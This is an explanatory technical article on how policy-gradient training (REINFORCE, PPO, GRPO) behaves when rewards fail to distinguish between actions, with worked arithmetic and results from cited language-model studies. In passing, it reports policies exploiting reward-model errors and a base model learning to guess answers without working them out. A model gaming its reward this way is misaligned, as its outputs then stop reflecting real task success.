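# What policy-gradient training does when rewards stop distinguishing between actions

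## How policy gradients turn rewards into changes of behaviour

Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from numerical scores on its actions, called rewards, rather than from worked examples. A policy-gradient algorithm samples some actions from the model, collects the reward for each, and changes the model's parameters to make the better-rewarded actions more probable. Williams (1992) stated the basic rule for small networks of randomly firing units in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. AI developers now use descendants of this rule to further train language models that have already learned to predict text. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one version, in which a program checks the answers, as the dominant way to train reasoning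 models.

The rule works by comparing the rewards for different answers. If every answer earns the same reward, or if a coin flip sets the rewards, the comparison provides no useful information, but the algorithm still samples answers and computes updates. Whether the model then stays the same, changes randomly, or changes in a consistent direction depends on parts of the algorithm that get little attention when rewards are informative.

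### The policy and the update

The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments of which text consists. The network takes in the prompt and the text so far and puts out one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

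Every token has a probability above zero, and the probabilities sum to one, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. A sampler draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of the answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) treats each token as an action. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as one action. This approach is simpler and fits the common setup in which the whole answer receives a single reward. An answer sampled in training is called a *rollout*.

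Williams's algorithm, REINFORCE, makes this change to the parameters θ after sampling an answer y to a prompt x:

change in θ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here α is the step size and r is the reward. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer y more likely. The *baseline* b is a reference value, and r − b is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes y more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero produces no change.

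Suppose a policy has only three possible answers to the prompt "What is 7 × 8?": 54 with probability 0.5, 56 with probability 0.3 and 58 with probability 0.2. Its only parameters are the three answers' logits, which a softmax turns into these probabilities. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. With respect to another answer's logit, the gradient is the negative of that other answer's probability. For 56, the gradient is therefore (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2), in the order 54, 56, 58.

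The correct answer, 56, now earns a reward of 1 and the wrong ones earn 0, with the policy's average reward, 0.3, as the baseline. If the sampler draws 56, the advantage is 0.7, and the logits of 54, 56 and 58 move by (−0.35, +0.49, −0.14) at a step size of 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice. The probability of 56 rises from 30% to 48%. If the sampler draws 54, the advantage is −0.3 and the logits move by (−0.15, +0.09, +0.06). The probability of 54 falls, but the probability of 58 rises along with that of 56, even though 58 is also wrong. A single negative update lowers the probability of the sampled answer but contains no information about which other answers should gain it.

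### Why only differences in reward count

The sum of all the answer probabilities is 1 whatever the parameters are, so the sum cannot change when the parameters do. Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, it follows that

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0,

and therefore, for any constant c, the average of c · ∇ log π(y | x) over answers from the policy is c · 0 = 0.

Williams uses this zero-mean identity to prove that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The expected reward is Σ π(y | x) r(y), and its gradient is the average of r(y) ∇ log π(y | x). Subtracting b from every reward changes this average by b times the average of ∇ log π(y | x), which is zero. So the average REINFORCE update points along the gradient of expected reward for any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer being scored. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states the same condition for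 language models, where the baseline may differ from prompt to prompt. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy.

The same two lines show that the expected gradient is zero when every answer earns the same reward, whether that reward is +1, −1 or 1,000. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt therefore does not change the expected gradient, so the sign of a reward has no meaning of its own. If 56 earns −1 and the other answers earn −2, the expected update is the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. The identity also holds for each prompt separately, so the expected gradient is still zero if rewards are high on easy prompts and low on hard ones, but equal for all answers to any one prompt.

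The discussion so far concerns averages over every answer the policy could give, but an actual update uses only a few of those answers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) states that the expectation in its formula stands for an average over a finite batch of samples. That average can be nonzero even when the true average is zero.

Suppose every answer in the example gets a reward of +1, and each update uses one sample and no baseline. Half the time the sample is 54, and a step of size 1 then raises the probability of 54 from 50% to 68%. If every answer gets −1 instead, the same sample lowers it to 32%. In both cases, the changes to the logits average to zero over the possible samples. The logit of 54, for example, rises by 0.5 half the time and falls by 0.5 the other half. But a training run updates the policy after one sample and draws the next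 sample from the updated policy.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared baselines that leave the expected gradient the same and give the sampled updates equal variance. The learning curves still differed qualitatively, because a baseline that is too low tends to reinforce whatever actions the policy happened to sample. A policy can therefore move even when its expected gradient is zero, and much of what happens under uninformative rewards is movement of this kind.

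### Where the rewards come from

Most rewards used to train language models come from one of two sources. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the standard method. Human labellers first write demonstrations, which the language model learns to imitate. Labellers then rank four to nine answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, a policy-gradient algorithm trains the language model, using the reward model's scores as rewards.

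The reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores, and the gap between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the absolute level of a learned reward is a convention. The InstructGPT team set it by shifting the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term and used the method for mathematics problems and for instructions with checkable constraints. It gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Ties are much more common under this scheme than under a reward model, which outputs a real number and rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score.

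### What PPO and GRPO add

InstructGPT and *Tulu 3* used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm by Schulman and colleagues. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so it helps to take several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts, but with plain REINFORCE this often leads to destructively large changes. To prevent this, PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and under the policy that produced the batch. *Clipping* limits how far this ratio can usefully move. With the limit at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

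Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update. But *Uncalibrated Reasoning* notes that clipping biases the update, which means that it no longer equals the true gradient on average.

Clipping can only block an update. If the advantage is zero, the clipped term is zero at every ratio. Clipping also has no effect on the first step after sampling, when all the ratios are 1. Because the limit is proportional, it allows larger absolute changes in probability for likely tokens than for unlikely ones. A ratio of 1.2 raises a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. For this reason, *AgentMath* (2025) raises the upper limit, a recent practice meant to help the policy learn unlikely tokens.

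PPO also needs a baseline. It trains a value function, usually a further large network, to predict the reward still to come from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, removed that network. Its algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

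Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If two answers in a group of eight are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. DeepSeek's own run used 64 answers per question and a learned reward model, but GRPO has since become the usual algorithm for RLVR.

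The group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, which seems to break the rule about baselines, but the effect is trivial. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "leave-one-out" baseline, the mean of the other answers' rewards, which respects the rule. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that subtracting the full group mean gives the same advantages multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. A slightly larger step size makes up for this. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes what the algorithm optimizes. The division also fails when all the rewards are equal, because the standard deviation is then zero. Implementations therefore add a small constant to the denominator, and every advantage in such a group is zero.

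### Terms that do not depend on the reward

Most training objectives include other terms besides the reward. One is the *KL penalty*, which pulls the policy towards a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from the policy, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. InstructGPT's developers added the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

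Algorithms apply the KL penalty in different places. InstructGPT subtracts it from the reward token by token, so two answers that the reward model scores equally can still have different total rewards. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead of including it in the advantage, so it still affects training when all the advantages are zero. Several recent RLVR recipes, including *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop the penalty to encourage exploration.

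*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. It is defined as −Σ π log π, with the natural logarithm. For the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely answers. For 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.11. An *entropy bonus* is a term in the objective that increases with entropy, so it pushes the policy towards more even choices regardless of the task reward. Schulman and colleagues listed it as an optional part of PPO and left it out of their robotics comparison. The idea goes back at least to experiments Williams reported in 1992.

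### The ways in which rewards can fail to distinguish

"The reward carries no information" can describe several situations that affect the policy differently. The table below compares them using the arithmetic question. The policy answers 54, 56 and 58 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, except in the last row, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.0001 and 0.3999. The expected push is the average REINFORCE update to the three logits at a step size of 1. The final column gives the share of GRPO groups of eight in which all the rewards are equal, which makes every advantage zero.

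| Reward | For 54 | For 56 | For 58 | Expected push on the logits | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15, +0.21, −0.06 | 6% |
| Constant, positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Constant, negative | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 100% |
| Nearly constant | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.0015, +0.0021, −0.0006 | 6% |
| Random | coin flip, 0 or 1 | coin flip, 0 or 1 | coin flip, 0 or 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8% |
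| Informative, but out of reach | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.00006, +0.0001, −0.00004 | 99.9% |

A **constant reward** is the same whatever the policy does, so the policy can't learn from it which actions are better. If an algorithm's baseline equals the reward, it makes no reward-driven update. This is always the case in GRPO, whose baseline is the mean reward of a group of sampled answers. PPO's value function has to learn the constant first. Until it does, training pushes the probability of every sampled answer up if the baseline is too low and down if it is too high. Only through this mismatch can "always praised" and "always punished" have different effects on the policy.

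With a **nearly constant reward**, there is still something to learn, but the expected gradient is small. In the table, the correct answer is better by 0.01 instead of 1, which makes the expected gradient a hundred times smaller. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers is small, even if the average reward is far below what is possible. RLHF can reach this state when nearly all the answers earn about the same high score, which is called *reward saturation*.

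GRPO behaves differently because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.90 and 0.91 therefore yield practically the same advantages as 0 and 1. This helps when the 0.01 difference reflects quality, but it also amplifies differences that are accidents of the reward model.

A **random reward** varies independently of the answer. Its expected gradient is zero for almost the same reason as before: when the advantage and the log-probability gradient are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the log-probability gradient averages zero. Unlike a constant reward, though, a random reward still changes the policy in individual updates. If a coin flip sets the reward for each of eight answers, more than 99% of groups contain both rewards and so produce full-sized advantages. These push the policy in directions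 that cancel only over many draws. The cancellation is also easy to disrupt, because it depends on treating all answers alike, which clipping, for example, does not do.

When rewards are constant or random, the policy's choice of answer has no influence on the reward. Psychologists who study animal learning would say that the subject lacks control over the outcome.

In the last row, the reward function works correctly and can distinguish 56 from the other answers. But the policy gives 56 only once in 10,000 samples, so only about one group of eight in 1,250 will contain it. All the other groups consist of wrong answers with equal rewards. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem exploration inefficiency and describes it as a critical failure mode of RLVR.

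The rewards logged in training make this case hard to distinguish from a constant reward of zero, and the algorithm's arithmetic is identical in the two cases for nearly every update. More sampling cannot help when the reward is really constant, but here a larger group, an easier version of the prompt or a single demonstration of the right answer could supply the missing comparison.

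## Constant rewards, positive and negative

When the reward is constant, the expected gradient is zero, but each sampled answer still changes the policy if the baseline differs from the reward.

### What a single update does

Suppose a policy gives the answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its only parameters are the three logits. Every answer earns the same reward, there is no baseline, and the step size is 1, large enough to make the effects visible. If the sampler draws A and the reward is +1, the logits change by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and A's probability rises to 0.741. If the reward is −1, the logits change by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and A's probability falls to 0.438, just below B's. The table gives the new probabilities of A, B and C after each possible draw.

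| Answer drawn | Chance of this draw | After a reward of +1 | After a reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.741, 0.184, 0.075 | 0.438, 0.441, 0.120 |
| B | 30% | 0.322, 0.590, 0.088 | 0.808, 0.110, 0.082 |
| C | 10% | 0.413, 0.279, 0.308 | 0.710, 0.263, 0.026 |

For either reward, the changes to each logit average zero, yet no draw leaves the policy where it was.

Punishing A flattens the policy, but punishing C sharpens it. C falls from 10% to 2.6%, B also loses probability, and A gains what both lose. This happens because REINFORCE raises the logits of the unsampled answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so A's logit rises by 0.6 and B's by only 0.3. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the punished answer gets less likely. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in GRPO training of language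 models, where negative updates to improbable tokens concentrate the distribution on the most likely token.

Two experiments on language models are consistent with this account. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan et al., 2025) rescaled the advantages of selected tokens in wrong answers. Penalizing the most likely tokens more strongly raised the policy's entropy, while penalizing the least likely tokens more strongly lowered it. *BAPO* (2025) relaxed the lower clipping limit, so the update included more low-probability tokens with negative advantages. Entropy then fell faster and performance got worse.

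A constant negative reward therefore does not guarantee a varied policy. In the example with A, B and C, the entropy starts at 0.90. After one step, it averages 0.81 if the reward is always +1 and 0.84 if it is always −1.

### Two actions and a random walk

With only two actions, the whole policy depends on one number, the difference d between their logits. The probability of action 1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). For a constant reward c, a step size α and no baseline, the update rule gives:

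- if the sampler draws action 1 (probability p), d changes by +2αc(1 − p);
- if it draws action 2 (probability 1 − p), d changes by −2αcp.

The factor of 2 appears because each draw moves the two logits in opposite directions. The mean and variance of the change are

mean = p · 2αc(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 2αcp = 0

variance = 4α²c² [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = 4α²c² p(1 − p)

The variance of the gradient estimate depends on the constant reward c only through c², so rewards of +1 and −1 give the same variance. Subtracting a baseline b replaces c with c − b.

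The logit difference therefore follows a random walk with no preferred direction, whether the constant reward is positive or negative. Its steps are largest when the two actions are equally likely (p = 0.5). At p = 0.99 the variance of the steps is about a twenty-fifth as large, so a policy that strongly favors one action moves away from it slowly. With small steps, the policy spends most of a long run near one action or the other and occasionally switches between them.

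The sign of the reward does affect the individual steps. Take p = 0.9 and a step size of 1. If the reward is +1, nine draws in ten raise p to 0.917, and the tenth cuts it to 0.598. If the reward is −1, nine draws in ten lower p to 0.880, and the tenth raises it to 0.982. A constant positive reward thus makes the likelier action more probable in many small steps and less probable in rare large ones, while a constant negative reward does the reverse. The mean cube of the change, 8α³c³ p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), therefore depends on the sign of c. But it shrinks with the cube of the step size, so it matters much less than the variance when steps are small.

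A learned baseline limits how far the walk can go. Suppose the baseline starts at zero and closes 1% of the remaining gap to the constant after each sample. The gap after n samples is then c · 0.99ⁿ, and the variances of all the steps add up to at most about 50α²c². With a step size of 0.01 and a reward of +1 or −1, the total change in d has a standard deviation of at most 0.07. A change of 0.07 would move an evenly split policy to about 52% for one action.

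### Committal and non-committal baselines

Theorists study these effects in *bandits*, problems with a single situation and a few actions, or arms, each with its own reward. Chung and colleagues used a bandit whose three arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy began with 88% of its probability on the worthless arm and less than 1% on the best one. They trained it with the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the update according to how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. For a softmax policy, this amounts to changing only the sampled action's logit:

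change in z(a) = α(r − b) / π(a)

Under the ordinary policy gradient, a sampled action's logit changes by α(r − b)(1 − π(a)), which approaches zero as the action becomes certain. Under the natural gradient, the change approaches zero only if the advantage, r − b, does.

The experiment compared a baseline 0.5 below the one that minimizes variance with a baseline 0.5 above it, using 15 runs for each. With the lower baseline, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm that pays 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended on the best arm, though they could take longer. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour *committal* and the second *non-committal*. The higher baseline makes most advantages negative, which makes the policy less likely to repeat its recent choices.

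Chung and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that committal behaviour can be permanent. With two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0, a fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, a policy trained with the natural gradient has a positive probability of drawing the worse arm forever. If the baseline is −1, for instance, the worse arm has an advantage of +1, so each draw of it makes another more likely. Starting from an even split with a step size of 1, the probability of drawing the worse arm is 50% at first, then 88%, 96% and 98% if every earlier draw was also of the worse arm. These probabilities approach 100% so quickly that their infinite product, the probability of never drawing the better arm, is about 41%. In their simulations with this baseline, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs settled on the worse arm at three increasing step sizes.

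This argument applies even when both arms give the same reward, because it requires only that the arm the sampler keeps drawing has a positive advantage. If the baseline is too low, the policy can lock onto one arm just as firmly as when the rewards differ, and which arm it locks onto is random.

The effect also appeared in a multi-step task, a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms with three goals of different value. Lower baselines again made the policy's entropy fall faster. With the baseline one unit below the minimum-variance value, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

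### How fast an algorithm commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this observation into a measure called the *committal rate*. Imagine that the sampler draws the same action a at every step, and watch how quickly the probability of all the other actions disappears. The committal rate is the largest power κ for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵏ, with k = κ and t the number of steps. (Formally, it is the supremum of the powers for which t raised to that power, times 1 − π(a), stays bounded.)

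With positive rewards and no baseline, the ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. In the two-action case, each repeated draw of action 1 adds 2αc(1 − p) to d, which is roughly 2αc · exp(−d) once p is close to 1. So d grows like the logarithm of t, and 1 − p shrinks like 1/t. The natural gradient adds at least a fixed amount to d on each draw, so 1 − p shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. Dividing the ordinary gradient by its length also gives an infinite committal rate.

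A rate of 1 is the dividing line because the chance of drawing action 1 forever is the product of its probabilities p at all the steps, which is positive only if the 1 − p terms have a finite sum. Under the ordinary gradient, these terms shrink like 1/t and their sum is infinite, so the other action eventually gets drawn. Under the natural gradient, they shrink exponentially and their sum is finite, so the other action may never be drawn. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can reach the best policy with certainty only if its rate is at most 1 for every inferior action.

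Convergence can take a very long time, however. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient converges to the better arm in their two-armed problem, but in their experiments with a negative baseline, policies still got stuck near the worse arm.

A low committal rate does not guarantee learning either. If the baseline is higher than every reward, all advantages are negative and the natural gradient lowers the probability of whichever action it samples. The committal rate is then zero, but the policy never settles on any action, even the best one. Mei and colleagues call this *wandering*. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, a constant reward of −1 causes wandering, whereas a constant reward of +1 can cause permanent commitment. The sign of a constant reward therefore has a lasting effect here, which it does not have in the small-step random walk.

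A baseline that tracks the policy's average reward prevents the lock-in. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that it reduces the natural gradient's committal rate from infinity to 1. As one action comes to dominate, the average reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage shrinks towards zero. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so reduced variance cannot explain the effect. Escaping a suboptimal action may still be slow. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, a policy that started with 88% probability on the second-best action needed about eight million updates to leave it.

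These theorems cover small problems with exact baselines, so they don't settle what happens in a language model. They are still relevant because researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural policy gradient, as Mei and colleagues note.

### Updates whose average depends on the sign

The zero average also requires the answers to come from the policy that the algorithm is updating. Large training runs often break this condition by learning from answers that an older version of the policy, μ, produced. If the algorithm makes no correction for the difference, a constant reward c has the expected update

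c · Σ μ(y) ∇ log π(y)

which is generally not zero. With a positive c, the update pulls the policy towards μ, exactly as supervised training on μ's answers would. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that a method from Meta, AsymRE, does this in effect. AsymRE lowers the baseline by a constant, which is equivalent to adding a term that imitates the older policy.

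With a negative c, the update pushes the policy away from μ and never stops pushing, because log π can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses this for rewards of +1 and −1. The negative rewards drive logits towards minus infinity and, without safeguards, eventually make the model degenerate. PPO and GRPO reduce the problem by multiplying each term by the ratio of new to old probability, which restores the zero average as long as clipping does not interfere.

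The update rule can also make the sign of a constant reward matter. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) studies a rule whose expected update to each action's logit is π(a)(r(a) − b), where b is the baseline. If all rewards are equal and above the baseline, the most likely action's logit increases the most on average, and the policy becomes more concentrated. If they are equal and below the baseline, that logit decreases the most on average, and the policy moves towards equal probabilities.

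### Training on only right or only wrong answers

The nearest equivalent of constant praise or punishment in language-model research is training on only right or only wrong answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split the usual training into two versions, one that gave right answers a reward of +1 and ignored wrong ones, and another that gave wrong answers −1 and ignored right ones.

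They trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with eight answers per problem. They measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k also depends on how varied the answers are, because a model that always makes the same mistake won't do better with more attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results, in percent, on MATH's test problems and two sets of competition problems.

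| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

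Training on wrong answers alone produced almost all of the accuracy gain and did not lower pass@256. Training on right answers alone gave similar accuracy but lowered pass@256 below its starting value on all three tests. The AIME figures deserve less weight than the others because that test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems. The contrast was starker with Qwen3-4B, which reached 94.0% pass@1 on MATH when trained on wrong answers alone, level with GRPO's 93.9%, but did not improve when trained on right answers alone.

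To explain this, Zhu and colleagues worked out how a wrong answer changes the logits at each position in the text. If y is the sampled token and v any other token, the pushes are proportional to

- −π(y)(1 − π(y)) for the sampled token;
- +π(v)π(y) for each other token.

When a token is punished, the other tokens gain in proportion to their existing probability, so the model's earlier training determines where the probability goes. If the model is nearly certain of a token, as it is for much of ordinary grammar, the factor 1 − π(y) keeps the punishment small. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, the updates for that problem stop.

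The extra factor π(y) comes from differentiating the token's probability instead of its logarithm. It makes the penalty on rare tokens look smaller than it is under plain REINFORCE. With this factor, the probability of C in the earlier example would fall from 0.1 to 0.088 rather than to 0.026. The squeezing effect therefore almost disappears from this analysis, although an algorithm that uses log-probabilities still produces it.

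### Why wrong answers alone are informative

Giving a model −1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones differs from giving it a constant reward of −1, even though the model never receives a positive reward in either case. Adding 1 to both rewards gives 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, the usual reward for correctness. Since adding a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, training on wrong answers alone has the same expected gradient as training on right answers alone.

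Suppose B is the correct answer in the policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Rewarding only B gives an average push of (−0.18, +0.21, −0.03) on the three logits, and so does punishing only A and C. The two objectives differ only by a constant, because the total probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to 1.

The different results must therefore come from what the expected gradient leaves out, such as finite samples, finite steps and the reuse of answers from a slightly older policy. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the methods by the total weight they give to right and wrong answers. If a share p of the answers are right, right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and the baseline is a constant C, then right answers carry a total weight of (1 − C)p and wrong answers C(1 − p). Training on right answers alone corresponds to C = 0, training on wrong answers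 alone to C = 1, and GRPO's group mean to C = p, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Training only on right answers, as in one half of Zhu and colleagues' experiment, is thus like using a low baseline, and training only on wrong answers is like using a high one. The results resemble Chung and colleagues' committal and non-committal behaviour. Entropy fell quickly with right answers only and stayed near the base model's level with wrong answers only. With PPO and GRPO, entropy was between the two.

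Each method gets a truly constant reward on some problems. When the model already solves a problem every time, training on right answers alone gives every sample a reward of +1, with no baseline. The updates can't improve accuracy on that problem, but they keep reinforcing whichever solutions happen to be sampled. Training on wrong answers alone makes no updates on such a problem. It does poorly on problems that the model never solves, where every sample earns −1. The expected gradient is then zero, and individual updates make the sampled answers less likely without indicating which answer is right.

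### When one kind of answer is not enough

Later work found that how well wrong-answer training works depends on the model. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train on both right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either kind alone, but less than with both. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, training on either kind alone made performance worse.

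The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had only general pretraining, and it failed in two ways. When it trained only on right answers, its reward dropped sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without working them out. When it trained only on wrong answers, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and its output eventually degenerated into garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeated punishment, which keeps moving probability from likely tokens to others, including irrelevant ones.

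They criticize the earlier study for using a simple training set and few models. The choice of training set may matter a good deal. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved 63% of MATH's test problems at the first attempt, so it probably gave some right answers to most of the training problems. On harder problems, a larger share of the punishment would be constant. Neither study tested this directly, and differences between the models could also explain the disagreement.

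More direct evidence comes from *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies checks that can prove an answer wrong but not right, such as a handful of public tests for a computer program. On CodeContests problems, about a fifth of the answers from Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests were still incorrect. The method penalizes only the failures and multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed. If three of 16 answers pass, the failures get a weight of 3/16, and if none pass, they get a weight of zero. The penalty on an answer also fades once the policy makes that answer less likely than the reference model does.

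This weighting outperformed the same method without it, both on the training benchmark and on unseen ones. The comparison supports the idea that a model learns more from failures when it also has better answers available. It does not isolate the effect on groups in which every answer failed, because the weighting also reduces the influence of groups with only a few passes.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, learning only from failures also improved pass@1 less than GRPO did. On CodeContests, their method raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 25.0% to 26.9%, while GRPO raised it to 37.2%. At pass@512, their method reached 67.0%, while GRPO reached 48.5%, below the base model's 51.1%.

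A small positive reward for right answers may be enough to avoid the worst of both extremes. Zhu and colleagues gave right answers +0.1 and wrong ones −1, which is equivalent to using a constant baseline of about 0.91 with rewards of 0 and 1. On MATH, this matched the best pass@1 (76.6%) and was only 0.2 points below the base model at pass@256. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on Qwen2.5-7B-Math by giving positive advantages half the weight of negative ones. They also found that the ratio between the weights mattered more than their size.

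Weighting failures heavily can still hurt performance late in training. Decugis and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Runs that gave more weight to wrong answers kept their entropy high and improved quickly at first, but their reward later declined, their pass@100 fell and ordinary GRPO caught up. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90% of the total weight change was in the output layer, and most of that layer's change was along a single direction. The proposed explanation is that programs can be wrong in many unrelated ways, so when the algorithm adds up the pushes away from all of them, the differences largely cancel and leave a general push against tokens that do not belong in code.

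## Nearly constant rewards and saturation in training from human feedback

In RLHF, the usual problem is a reward that is almost constant rather than exactly constant. In 2023, Razin and colleagues proved a limit on how large the expected gradient can be in that case.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Take a single prompt. Let V be the policy's average reward on it, s the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers, and L the length of an answer in tokens. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

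‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ s^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the expected gradient. The factor γ is the most that a small change in the parameters can move the logits at any position in the text, relative to the size of the change. The average reward V does not appear on the right side, so the limit is the same whether a policy's answers are all equally bad or all equally good. If s falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, the limit falls by a factor of 100.

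If an answer's reward differs from V by more than a chosen distance c, the proof temporarily replaces that reward with V. All rewards are then within c of V. Since a constant reward contributes nothing to the expected gradient, only the deviations from V count, and they contribute at most 2Lγc. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, the answers with replaced rewards have a total probability of at most s²/c², so restoring their real rewards adds at most 4Lγs²/c². Setting c = s^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to s^(2/3), and they sum to the stated limit.

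The power of 2/3 comes from this particular proof. With V as the baseline, the expected gradient is the average of (r − V) ∇log π, and the norm of ∇log π is at most 2Lγ. The norm of the expected gradient is therefore at most 2Lγ times the average distance between the reward and V. That average distance is at most s, which gives a bound of 2Lγs, so the gradient shrinks faster as s approaches zero than the theorem guarantees.

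The same limit applies to PPO on the first step after sampling, when the current policy is still the one that generated the answers. On later steps the gradient can differ, but only by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved.

### Why Adam does not rescue these prompts

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Small gradients can therefore still produce normal steps. But Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch of prompts. If one prompt contributes a gradient of length 1 and another a gradient of length 0.01, the first still has a hundred times the influence after rescaling. A higher learning rate leaves the ratio unchanged too. (GRPO is different, since it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately.)

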